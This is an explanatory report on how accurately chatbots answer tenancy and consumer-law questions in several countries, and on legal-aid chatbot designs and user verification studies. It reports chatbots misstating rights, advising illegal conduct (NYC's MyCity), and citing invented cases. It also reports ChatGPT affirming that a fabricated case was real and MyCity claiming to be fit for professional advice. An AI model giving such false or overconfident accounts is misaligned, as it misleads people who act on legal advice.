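Few published tests cover chatbots' knowledge of the Renters' Rights Act. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports a November 2026 comparison in which the estate agency 1st Avenue asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google AI Mode what to look for when renting a flat. The agency has a commercial interest in whether renters rely on chatbots or on agents.

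Claude explained that periodic tenancies, which run month to month with no end date, replaced fixed terms in England on 1 May 2026. Google advised the renter to check whether the contract was fixed-term or rolling and whether it had a break clause, which lets someone end a fixed term early. ChatGPT also mentioned break clauses and the length of the tenancy, and described its advice as UK-wide. That advice doesn't fit most new private lets in England, or those in Scotland, where private tenancies are also open-ended.

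This is weak evidence about deadlines. The agency asked one general question that didn't name a country or a legal problem, so a chatbot could give a useful reply without mentioning the reform. Claude's answer also assumed the renter was in England, which would have misled someone in Belfast. One reply from each product can't show how often that product would give the same advice.

A tenant came to the University of Sussex's housing clinic with nine legal claims that AI had clearly influenced, about matters such as missing safety certificates and noise. The advisers found that the problems were real but only one claim, about the deposit, was still feasible. The dispute dated back to 2022, so it wasn't a test of the new law. Also, people whose chatbot answers were correct may have had no reason to visit the clinic.

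The September notice would make a more informative test. Researchers could ask each chatbot for the last day to challenge the increase, first without the start date and then with it. They could repeat the question for a home in Scotland and for a notice served in April. An accurate chatbot would ask for the missing date and, once given it, answer 30 November. It would change the answer to 28 September for Scotland, and would warn the tenant with the April notice that the tribunal could still raise the rent above the landlord's figure.

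## Checking a remedy in a consumer dispute

An answer about faulty goods can direct the shopper to the wrong company, or to a remedy the law doesn't yet allow, even if all its dates are correct.

To check a remedy, a buyer needs to know whom to claim against and in what order the remedies apply. The claim is usually against the shop that sold the goods, but the maker may have promised a free repair, and a credit card issuer is sometimes liable too. Many laws let the seller try a repair before the buyer can insist on a refund. A complete answer also covers who has to prove the fault, whether the buyer may act alone, for instance by withholding a payment, and which court or other body decides if the other side refuses. Passengers with a cancelled flight face the same questions, with the airline in place of the shop.

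### A washing machine that fails on day 40

Suppose a buyer orders a new washing machine online from a retailer, which delivers it on 1 September 2026. The machine stops working 40 days later, on 11 October, and the buyer asks a chatbot, "Can I have my money back?"

In England, the buyer can't insist on a refund yet. The short-term right to reject faulty goods, described in the official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, lasts 30 days and in this case ended on 1 October. The buyer can now choose a free repair or a replacement, and can claim a refund or a price reduction if that fails. A fault that appears in the first six months counts as present at delivery unless the retailer proves otherwise. The retailer must also pay for any inspection during that time, according to IBTimes UK. A buyer who paid by credit card can also claim against the card issuer under Section 75. Downes explains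 in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that this rule applies to items costing between £100 and £30,000.

The answer changes if "day 40" means 40 days after the order. The English period for rejecting goods starts the day after the last of several events, one of which is the retailer's notice that it has finished any installation it agreed to do. If the buyer ordered a machine on 1 September and the retailer installed it on 14 September, the buyer can reject it until 14 October. If the machine fails on 11 October, the buyer has three more days to demand a refund, but a chatbot that didn't ask about installation would probably recommend a repair. The Irish Statute Book's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* (2022) also gives 30 days but counts the day of installation, so the same buyer in Dublin would have only until 13 October.

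A German buyer has no 30-day right to a refund, but can choose between repair and replacement. The German government's page *Legal guarantee of conformity for goods* explains that the claim is against the seller, who pays for transport and materials. If the seller doesn't repair or replace the goods within a reasonable time, the buyer can withdraw from the contract or reduce the price.

Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Recht auf Reparatur kommt* (2026), a guide from the city's consumer advice centre, explains that in Germany, choosing a repair now extends the two-year guarantee once, by 12 months, for purchases made since 31 July 2026. The guarantee on this machine would then last until September 2029. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1799* (2026), the bill behind the change, requires the seller to tell the buyer about the choice and the extension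 before starting work. A model trained before the summer of 2026 might leave out both the extension and the seller's duty to tell the buyer. According to the Bundestag, the final version of the bill also allows but doesn't require the seller to lend the buyer a machine free of charge.

Australia sets no fixed number of days for a refund. The Australian Consumer Law divides faults into major and minor. *Aussies still struggling to get refunds for faulty products*, from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, states that retailers must give a refund or replacement for a major fault. For a minor one, the retailer can usually offer a repair first. A fault that nobody can fix within a reasonable time would probably count as major, while a blocked pump would not. So a chatbot has to ask what is wrong with the machine.

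In California, the maker and the retailer both give an unwritten promise that new goods are fit for ordinary use. Under section 1791.1 of the state's Civil Code, this implied warranty lasts as long as the written one, but at least 60 days and at most one year, so it covers day 40. The buyer usually starts with the maker's written warranty. If the maker can't fix the machine after a reasonable number of attempts, section 1793.2 requires a replacement or a refund. These rules cover goods sold at retail in California, so if the buyer ordered from an out-of-state website, it may matter where the sale took place.

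The table assumes that the 40 days run from delivery and that the Californian machine came with a written warranty.

| Question | England | Germany | Australia | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the buyer ask first? | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer | Usually the maker |
| What can the buyer demand on day 40? | Repair or replacement | Repair or replacement | Refund or replacement for a major fault, usually a repair for a minor one | Repair |
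| When can the buyer get a refund? | If the repair or replacement fails | If the retailer doesn't fix the fault in a reasonable time | Immediately, for a major fault | After a reasonable number of failed repairs |
| Who must prove when the fault arose? | The retailer, for six months | The retailer, for 12 months | The buyer | The buyer |
| Can the buyer cancel an online order without a fault? | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Not in general | Not in general |
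| Who can decide the dispute? | County court | Court, or a conciliation body if both sides agree | State tribunal or court | Small claims court, up to $12,500 |

"Contact the manufacturer" is reasonable advice for the Californian buyer. In England or Germany, the seller is responsible for the repair, so the same advice sends the buyer to the wrong company. This kind of jurisdiction error is hard to notice because the advice contains no number, statute or foreign term.

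A chatbot that relies on official pages can also get the remedy wrong. The German government's page still gives six months as the period in which the retailer bears the burden of proof. A reform extended this to one year for purchases since 1 January 2022, as legislative papers in the Landesrecht Sachsen-Anhalt database show. The mistake makes no difference if a machine fails on day 40, but a buyer whose machine failed in the eighth month might pay for an expert report that the law didn't require. The page also recommends the European Commission's online dispute platform, which the Commission closed in July 2025.

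### Cancellation, guarantee and warranty

Three rights can apply to the washing machine, and answers often confuse them. The right to cancel an online purchase lets a buyer in England or Germany return the machine even if it works perfectly. The legal guarantee covers faults, binds the seller and costs the buyer nothing (England has an equivalent under another name). A warranty is a voluntary promise, often from the maker, who decides how long it lasts and what it covers.

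If a chatbot applies the 14-day cancellation period to the broken machine, it will tell the buyer they are nearly four weeks too late, although the retailer still owes them a free repair. If it confuses the legal guarantee with the warranty, a buyer whose one-year warranty has expired may think they have no rights left.

Retailers' own customer service made both mistakes before general chatbots were widely used for shopping problems. In 2023, Which? testers contacted seven large retailers for *Major retailers' online chat functions give dodgy faulty goods advice*, using chats that included human and automated agents. Which? found that all seven retailers gave inconsistent advice. Amazon's chat told testers they had no rights because the warranty had expired. Amazon replied that the testers hadn't suggested the items were faulty on receipt. Apple's chat gave 14 days as the deadline for returning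 a faulty iPhone that was less than 30 days old.

Since 31 July 2026, consumers in Germany have had a fourth right that is easy to confuse with these. Makers of washing machines, smartphones and some other goods must repair them for years after the sale, even if the owner caused the damage, but can charge a reasonable price. For washing machines, the duty generally lasts ten years from the date the last unit of that model went on the market.

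Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg therefore advises buyers to go to the seller first while the legal guarantee lasts. A chatbot that recommended the new "right to repair" on day 40 could lead the buyer to pay for a repair that the seller has to do for free. The centre describes the new right as independent of the guarantee, but the government's bill limited it to goods for which the buyer has no claim against the seller. Either way, the buyer of this machine should start with the retailer.

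Since 27 September 2026, sellers in Germany have had to display one label for the legal guarantee and another for any warranty, according to Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg. Shoppers can use these labels to check which of the two rights a chatbot's answer describes.

### What the Which? scores measure

Which? has run the best-known tests of chatbots on consumer questions. In September 2025, it tested six tools on 40 questions from a UK location, using a clean browser each time, and it published the results that November. Its experts, including staff from its legal and money helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning users to get professional advice.

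In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance and marked the answers on similar criteria. The table gives percentages.

| Tool | 2025 test, overall score | 2026 money test, overall score | 2026 money test, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
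| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested | Not tested |

The overall scores are experts' marks for quality across all the topics, not the share of correct answers. DIGIT reports that Perplexity scored 72% for accuracy, which is also an expert mark, although The Star's *'Glaring errors'* (2026) reported that it gave "72% correct answers".

Each of the four groups of questions, on money, law, health and consumer rights, included one with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. In the money group, that question was how to invest a £25,000 tax-free savings allowance, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? adjusted their score to make it comparable.

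The questions were different in 2026, so the lower scores that year aren't evidence that the tools had become worse. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results when OpenAI tested it with search switched on.

The newer test still found errors that would matter in a consumer dispute. ChatGPT directed users who had lost track of a pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information irrelevant to a British buyer. For example, ChatGPT and Gemini said insurers check the previous 60 to 180 days for existing medical conditions, while British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who followed that answer could leave out an illness the insurer expected them to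 declare.

### Errors about what a consumer may demand

The chatbots' individual mistakes in the 2025 test are more useful than their scores for checking a remedy. When asked about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, Gemini advised withholding money. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that this can leave the dispute in deadlock and put the customer in breach of contract. Withholding payment isn't always unlawful, because a contract may make the last instalment due only when the work is finished. But Gemini had no contract to consult, so its advice was too definite. It also didn't suggest getting legal advice before going to the small claims court.

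On delayed and cancelled flights, all the tools' answers suggested that passengers could get compensation only if the airline was at fault. Under the law, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. A passenger who believed the chatbot might drop a valid claim if the airline blamed the weather. Copilot's answer also overstated passengers' rights by saying they could get a full refund for any cancellation or delay. Meta AI's answer got both the length of delay and the amount of compensation wrong.

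The broadband question was about speeds slower than the provider had promised. Under a voluntary code from the regulator Ofcom, customers of the providers that have signed up can leave their contract without a penalty if the problem continues. ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI overlooked that some providers haven't signed. AI Overviews and Meta AI also claimed that customers could leave any contract without a penalty, so a customer whose provider hasn't signed could face an exit fee for cancelling. Taranukhin and Shwartz would call this an error of authority status, because the tools treated a voluntary code as a rule that binds every provider. Google's Gemini app avoided the mistake.

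Laughlin also reports that the tools often overlooked differences within the UK, particularly on legal questions, but doesn't give examples or figures. In the washing machine case, an answer that assumed the buyer was in England would give a buyer in Glasgow the correct remedy, because the Consumer Rights Act applies throughout the UK. But it would name the county court, whereas a small claim in Scotland goes through the sheriff court's simple procedure.

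Which? chose these examples because they were worrying, so they can't show how common such errors are. But they include mistakes that a multiple-choice test can miss. In CrossLex, which has questions on consumer cases, a model picks from prepared conclusions, so the test doesn't check whether the model would tell a customer to stop paying.

The tools also did some things well in these tests. Laughlin considers them very useful for basic research, and in 2026 most of them asked for the user's salary and deposit before estimating a mortgage. In an early Which? test, ChatGPT gave decent overviews of how to return faulty goods and what evidence to collect, but it didn't name the laws a buyer could cite. Similarly, when Ryan and Hardie asked about a washing machine in 2023, the chatbots named the right statute only after a follow-up. A buyer who knows the statute still needs to find out whether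 it allows a refund on day 40 or only a repair.

### When the owner caused the damage

Chatbot answers about remedies for faulty goods sometimes leave out the requirement that the goods be faulty. Consumer Protection WA's *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (2026), from the regulator in Western Australia, describes a person who dropped a phone off a boat and a parent whose child threw an iPad on the floor. According to the AI answers they received, the first was entitled to a replacement and the second to a repair. Both asked the regulator to investigate, and it found no breach of the law because misuse had caused the damage.

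In Germany, the legal guarantee wouldn't cover either accident, but makers must now repair certain goods, including phones and tablets, even when the owner caused the damage. The owner could demand a repair at a reasonable price if one was possible and the maker's duty still applied to that model. "You are entitled to a repair" would therefore be wrong in Perth but correct in Hamburg, provided the chatbot mentioned the cost and named the maker.

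In a third Australian case, the buyer of a park home demanded a refund and cited several Supreme Court decisions. Some didn't exist, and others concerned matters such as health insurance and an appeal against a murder conviction. Regulators seldom have reason to write a warning about correct AI advice, so these cases can't show how often chatbots are wrong. The regulator also doesn't say which tools people used or what they typed. The phone's owner, for example, may have told the chatbot only that the phone had stopped working.

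### Writing the complaint

A chatbot can help a shopper write a complaint letter once they know which remedy to demand. *Waarom juristen niet kunnen worden vervangen door AI*, from HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, reports a study in which ten people used ChatGPT to deal with a sofa that developed faults after two years. All ten produced a usable letter of complaint within 15 minutes. A complaint has no strict legal form, so writing one takes little knowledge of procedural rules.

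Five participants also drafted a summons, the document that starts a Dutch court case, and did much worse. The best draft contained only 6 of the 14 required elements, and a judge can declare a summons with such gaps void. ChatGPT's answers to every participant included a warning that the draft was only a starting point. Several said they would have a professional check it, but three would have checked it themselves and then taken it to the bailiff.

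The participants rated their confidence at an average of 8.1 out of 10 for the letter and 7.7 for the summons, so they hardly noticed the difference in quality. The study gives no score for the first task, in which they had to work out their rights after the warranty had ended. A usable letter could therefore still have demanded the wrong remedy. Sending such a letter would probably do little harm if the seller refused and the buyer then checked the law, but the buyer could lose the case if a summons demanded the wrong remedy.

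## Answering from retrieved law and curated tools

A tribunal, legal aid organisation or city that builds its own legal-help chatbot can choose which documents the chatbot answers from. It can let the chatbot search a collection of statutes (retrieval) or have lawyers write the questions, rules and answers in advance (a curated tool). Retrieval covers more problems, but a curated tool gives the lawyers more control over each answer.

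A system that uses retrieval has to select documents for the right jurisdiction, find the provision that answers the question, and read it together with its exceptions. Someone also has to keep the collection current. A failure at any of these points can produce a wrong answer that cites a genuine source.

### Choosing the place's documents

Some American states copied parts of the same 1972 model law, so a search across all the states can return a passage that fits the question but sets another state's deadline. The simplest protection is to exclude documents from other jurisdictions before the search begins. This requires the home's location, which the chatbot often has to ask the user for.

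Filtering by state is too coarse where cities make their own rules. If the collection contains only state statutes, the chatbot may quote the state rule accurately but miss a city ordinance that gives the tenant more protection. Even the right filter solves only part of the problem. In CrossLex, a system that identified the place before searching achieved only a limited increase in answers that were both correct and properly sourced.

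### Finding the provision

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured how well a search finds the right provision. Their test, Housing Statute QA, has 6,853 yes-or-no questions on housing law, mostly about eviction, in more than 50 American states and territories. It comes from the Legal Services Corporation's database of eviction laws, for which legally trained researchers and students looked up the law in each place and recorded the statutes supporting each answer.

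The full collection contains about 1.8 million passages of state law. For each question, the researchers searched only the relevant state's passages, which numbered from about 11,000 to 156,000. The scores therefore don't reflect errors that would come from searching the wrong state's law.

The main difficulty is that a question and the law that answers it can use different words. One question asks whether Alabama law specifies "rebuttals available to tenants subject to eviction proceedings". The passages that answer it refer to a "defense" in an "action for possession", to a tenant who "may counterclaim", and to a landlord's "waiver" of the right to end the tenancy. They contain neither "rebuttal" nor "eviction".

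Statutes use general legal terms because one section has to cover many situations, while a tenant describes only one, such as an angry letter about a dog. Sections also refer to one another by number, such as "Section 35-9A-407", which a tenant would not type. The questions and their statutes averaged 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale of shared distinctive words, compared with 0.27 for a widely used test of general knowledge.

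Legal researchers wrote these questions, so a tenant's wording would probably match the statute even less. Builders can check this by testing their search on both kinds of wording, as *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) does for Canadian case law.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first ten results contained at least one, or all, of the recorded statutes. For the "expanded" columns, GPT-3.5 first wrote out the legal issue and the rules that might govern it, and the system added this text to the search.

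| Search method | At least one, question only | At least one, expanded | All, question only | All, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 40.8 | 51.1 | 18.3 | 23.8 |
| E5-large-v2, which compares meaning | 50.6 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| E5-mistral-7b, a larger model of the same kind | 65.3 | 68.8 | 35.8 | 39.3 |

Answering a question may take more than one of its recorded statutes, but it doesn't always take all of them, because the researchers split some multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no ones and a recorded statute may concern a different answer option. The real success rate therefore lies between the rate for finding at least one recorded statute and the rate for finding all of them. Even the best method found none of the recorded statutes in its first ten results for 31% of the questions.

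The kind of expansion also mattered. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step without being told to identify the legal issue and rules, E5-large-v2's score fell from 50.6% to 43.8%.

### From the right statute to the right answer

Finding the statute doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers gave two models the same questions with different supporting text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score 50%.

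| Text supplied | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-3.5's notes on the legal issue | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Retrieved statutes (best result) | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| The recorded statutes | 78.0 | 75.3 |

GPT-4o-mini still answered more than a fifth of the questions wrongly when given the recorded statutes. GPT-3.5's notes contained no retrieved law but raised the score by 20 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the statutes. Better yes-or-no answers therefore don't prove that the search works. General notes may be enough when most states have the same rule, but they are a poor source for the number of days in one state's statute.

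GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and current models probably make better use of a passage. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 500 of the same questions to test reward models, which score other models' answers. It supplies the correct statute and checks whether the reward model scores the conclusion that the statute supports higher than the opposite one. A good reward model could catch a misreading, but this test doesn't measure whether a system can find the statute.

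A service for one province may not need a compute-heavy search. In their Ontario test, Asaria and colleagues got their best result by training a small model on the task and combining it with a lightweight search. It scored 0.481 out of 1, equivalent to 13 of the 27 questions. Using larger, specialised search models or more training data did not improve the result.

Without search, the trained model still recalled the wrong sections. With search, the system could cite only provisions it had retrieved, so it invented none, but it sometimes chose the wrong one, which lowered its score.

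### Exceptions and amendments

Most searches rank passages by their similarity to the question, so they can miss an exception that doesn't resemble it. The exception may be in another section, under a heading about a different subject. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a system for searching Korean statutes that also followed the explicit links between provisions. It found relevant articles that a search by meaning had missed, and the improvement appeared with both search models tested.

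A missed exception can go unnoticed in testing, because an answer may be right for the wrong reason. Liang and colleagues give the examples of an answer that relies on rules for another kind of tenancy and one that omits the condition on which the rule depends. They therefore grade separately whether an answer

- addresses the issue the tenant raised,
- uses the right place and type of tenancy,
- states and applies the rule correctly, and
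- recognises exceptions or missing facts that could change the result.

A developer who grades only the final "yes" or "no" would pass an answer that was right for one tenant by luck, even though the same answer would be wrong for the next.

The statutes in Housing Statute QA are mostly from 2021, which suits a fixed test but would be dangerous in a public service because they may have been amended since. Replacing old texts with new ones isn't enough, because some questions, like those in the French tax test, depend on an earlier version. Someone has to maintain every version, with its dates, for as long as the chatbot is in use.

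### JusticeBot and ChatGPT in Quebec

JusticeBot is a curated tool for tenancy disputes. The Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal built it with Quebec's housing tribunal and launched it in summer 2021. Users choose answers to a series of simple questions written by legal experts. Their choices lead to information that the experts have checked and to examples of past cases, and the same choices always produce the same information.

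In early 2023, *ChatGPT as an Artificial Lawyer?* (Tan, Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) compared JusticeBot with ChatGPT on three invented disputes in Quebec. For a dispute about unpaid rent, ChatGPT named the correct tribunal. For one about a pest infestation, it gave provisions that resembled the real ones and had nearly the right numbers, but got key details wrong. For one about a dog that the lease didn't allow, it reproduced part of Quebec's human rights charter almost correctly, but the text had little bearing on the dispute.

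ChatGPT also cited an Ontario appeal called *Tan v. Bailey*. When the researchers asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT said yes and recommended looking it up in a legal database. The reference belonged to a different case, *R. v. Jennings*.

JusticeBot gave more accurate and complete information, partly because its questions brought up facts a tenant might not think to mention, such as whether the landlord had received notice of the problem. However, it could help only with situations its creators had foreseen. Tan, in *ChatGPT and JusticeBot*, gives the example of a tenant whose home has pests other than bed bugs. ChatGPT recognised the similarity to a bed bug problem, but a JusticeBot user might not realise they should choose the bed bug pathway.

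The comparison favoured JusticeBot in several ways. Its own developers ran the test, limited it mainly to the area of law their tool covered, and described the results without scoring them. ChatGPT has also improved greatly since 2023. The researchers' proposal to combine the tools is still useful. A language model would talk to the tenant and find the right pathway, which would supply the law.

### New York rules written as code

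In *Logical Lease Litigation*, Sehgal and Liu (2025) describe LogicLease, a tool of this mixed kind that they built for New York State. A language model turns the user's story into a short list of facts, and about 500 lines of code apply the law to them. The researchers wrote the code by hand from a state handbook on tenants' rights.

In one case, a landlord wants to evict a disabled tenant from a rent-stabilised flat in order to live there. The model records the landlord's reason, the tenant's disability and the absence of a court ruling, and the code then classifies the eviction as unlawful. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered that it would be lawful.

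LogicLease was right in all ten of its test cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini went wrong in three. The 100% score is weak evidence because Sehgal and Liu compiled the cases themselves. They mixed real and invented cases, shortened the descriptions to stay within usage limits, and checked the results against handbooks and online forums such as Reddit. A tool that was right three-quarters of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts.

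The code can also reach a wrong result without any programming error. If the handbook leaves out an exception, the code will too. If the tenant doesn't mention a disability, the code won't apply the rule that protects disabled tenants. LogicLease can ask a series of questions instead of relying on the tenant's account, which reduces the risk of missing facts but makes the tool slower to use.

### Legal aid rules in Missouri

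In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested a design that gives the model all the rules at once, so it needs no search. It helps tenants in Missouri find out whether a legal aid programme is likely to take their case before they wait in a telephone queue, sometimes for hours. The model applies each programme's intake rules, not tenancy law.

Ordinary code checks the applicant's location and the formal requirements. The model then reads the local programme's rules and the applicant's description of the problem. It can reply that the applicant probably qualifies or probably doesn't, or ask for another fact.

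In the main test, the researchers gave eight models the same 16 scenarios under three programmes' rules. The table shows the results for the best model, GPT-4-turbo. The published score, F1, reflects both missed and mistaken decisions. The number of correct decisions can be calculated from the other published rates.

| Programme | Length of its rules | Correct decisions | Published score, 0 to 1 |
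|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Missouri | 3,792 characters | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Western Missouri | 1,030 characters | 13 of 16 | 0.84 |
| Mid-Missouri | 1,437 characters | 11 of 16 | 0.69 |

The model did best with the longest and most detailed rules, but Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that Mid-Missouri's long list of grounds for accepting a case made it less accurate. With so few scenarios, the differences could also be due to chance. Two of the nine recorded errors were the researchers' own. In one, the model had correctly applied the rule that tenants in Kansas City qualify if they are at risk of eviction, even before a court case begins.

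The researchers wrote the instructions mainly to avoid turning away people who qualified. Across 384 decisions, the eight models made only three wrong rejections, compared with 49 wrong acceptances and 83 unnecessary questions. This balance is sensible for a first screening, because staff can still decline a case later. It would be less suitable for a chatbot that tells tenants whether they have a valid claim.

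A legal aid lawyer also reviewed 11 simulated conversations and judged the result correct in about three-quarters of them. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations, the model failed to ask a question that would have improved the intake. GPT-4-turbo did better than newer models, probably because the researchers had refined the instructions while using it. A service that changes its model may therefore have to rewrite and retest its instructions.

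### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages.

In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It had told reporters that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) explains that all three answers were wrong, although the rule on vouchers has rare exceptions.

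Official sources didn't prevent these mistakes. According to Quartz, the answer about tips cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. Quartz also asked the question about vouchers and got the opposite, correct answer. The chatbot told Entrepreneur that businesses didn't have to display the total price including any credit card surcharge, although a recent law, in force since February 2024, required it.

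Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city labelled it a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* pointed to the warnings and to the links that users could check.

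The city later improved some answers and, in March 2025, extended the chatbot to general city services. Its reliability was still in dispute that December, when the New York City Comptroller published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). When auditors asked about business rubbish disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. Small changes in word order, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also affected the replies.

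The city's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of responses recorded, not the number of questions asked. Counting every question gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 users who left feedback in July and August, 50 gave a thumbs down. But the chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in those two months, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave feedback.

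In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and suggested cutting it to save money. He put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

### Design choices and their costs

None of these studies compared all the designs on the same questions, so the evidence for individual design choices is stronger than the evidence for any complete system.

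| Design choice | Error it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude other places' documents before searching | Another place's rule | An extra question to the user, and separate documents for cities with their own rules |
| Search by meaning, with the legal issue written out first | A statute missed because it uses different words | A larger search model and a slower reply |
| Follow links between provisions | A missed exception | Work to record the links, and more text for the model to read |
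| Keep every version of a provision, with dates | An outdated rule | Permanent legal editing |
| Allow citations only to retrieved provisions | An invented section | No answer when the search finds nothing |
| Use pathways or code written by lawyers | An invented or inconsistent rule | Narrow coverage, and expert time for every new topic |

A small set of rules may not need a search. As in Missouri, the builder can give the model the full text, and staff can update it without a programmer. This becomes harder as the text grows, and the model can still misapply a rule in the text.

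Pathways written by lawyers are probably worth their cost for a few common questions where a mistake would be expensive, such as the deadline to challenge a rent increase. For less common problems, the chatbot can use retrieval and refer the user to an adviser when it finds no clear rule. If it is too cautious, it will turn away people it could have helped. In one sample, MyCity failed to respond to 23 of 48 questions it should have answered.

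All of these designs need testing before launch and after each change to the law or the model. MyCity's history suggests that testers should ask every question several times, in different words and with typing mistakes, and count the questions that get no answer. Lawyers also need to check the deadline, the remedy and the source in each reply, which makes thorough testing expensive even for a chatbot that covers only one city.

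## Checking an answer before acting on it

Tenants and shoppers who use a general chatbot have to check its answers themselves, and surveys suggest that many people tend to trust them. In September 2025, alongside its tests of chatbot answers, Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults. It found that 51% used AI to search the web. Of these, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. The survey also found that 12% said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice, and a third believed that AI draws on authoritative sources.

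*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, defines trust as an attitude towards a tool and reliance as acting on what the tool produces. So a person can generally trust a chatbot and still look up a deadline before taking time off work to go to court.

A later survey about people's own legal problems found that 1,428 of 3,287 people had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, according to *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) from the British legal charity JUSTICE. Of those, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot, and many of the disputes were about housing, debt or consumer matters. Only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, according to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. But people who had other help didn't necessarily use it to check the chatbot. Some asked the chatbot to check their lawyer's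 advice, according to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026).

### How often people check

Estimates of how often people check answers depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) directly asked 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. Those who checked said they mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and seldom compared several chatbots.

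People who describe a real legal problem mention checking much less often. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. About 17% reported checking the advice independently, and more than half of those had compared chatbots. In 30 discussions, the person asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before deciding what to do. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, so the true rates are probably higher.

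In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six general-knowledge questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. A browser extension logged the pages each person opened. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every question, and 63 opened none at all.

Participants showed no detectable difference in how often they checked right and wrong answers from the chatbot. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot checked more. Participants had a search button on every page and a small payment for accuracy, so people at home might check less. But a tenant facing eviction has much more at stake than the participants did, and might check more.

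People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it used emojis and a warm, enthusiastic style. This could be a particular problem in legal disputes, because some people in JUSTICE's survey were frightened and asked chatbots for emotional support as well as information.

### Advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

People may also skip checking because a chatbot's advice sounds like a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people to test whether they could tell a chatbot's advice from a lawyer's and which they would act on. The researchers wrote 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law, based on real posts to a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own field.

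In the first two experiments, each person read nine answers from GPT-4o and nine from the lawyers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

| Experiment | People | Did they know who wrote each answer? | Average for GPT-4o | Average for lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
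| Second | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice, and the second experiment confirmed this with new participants. Among people who knew the source, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They were still willing to act on advice they knew a chatbot had written, rating their willingness at 7.42.

In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer or a chatbot. Given one answer from each, someone using these ratings would pick the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. People therefore can't reliably tell from an answer's style who wrote it.

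Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was correct, so the results can't show whether people preferred the worse answers. The researchers suggest readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, because GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read. The lawyers may also have sounded less certain. One told a tenant with a dog that a possible argument against the landlord was "a hard argument to make".

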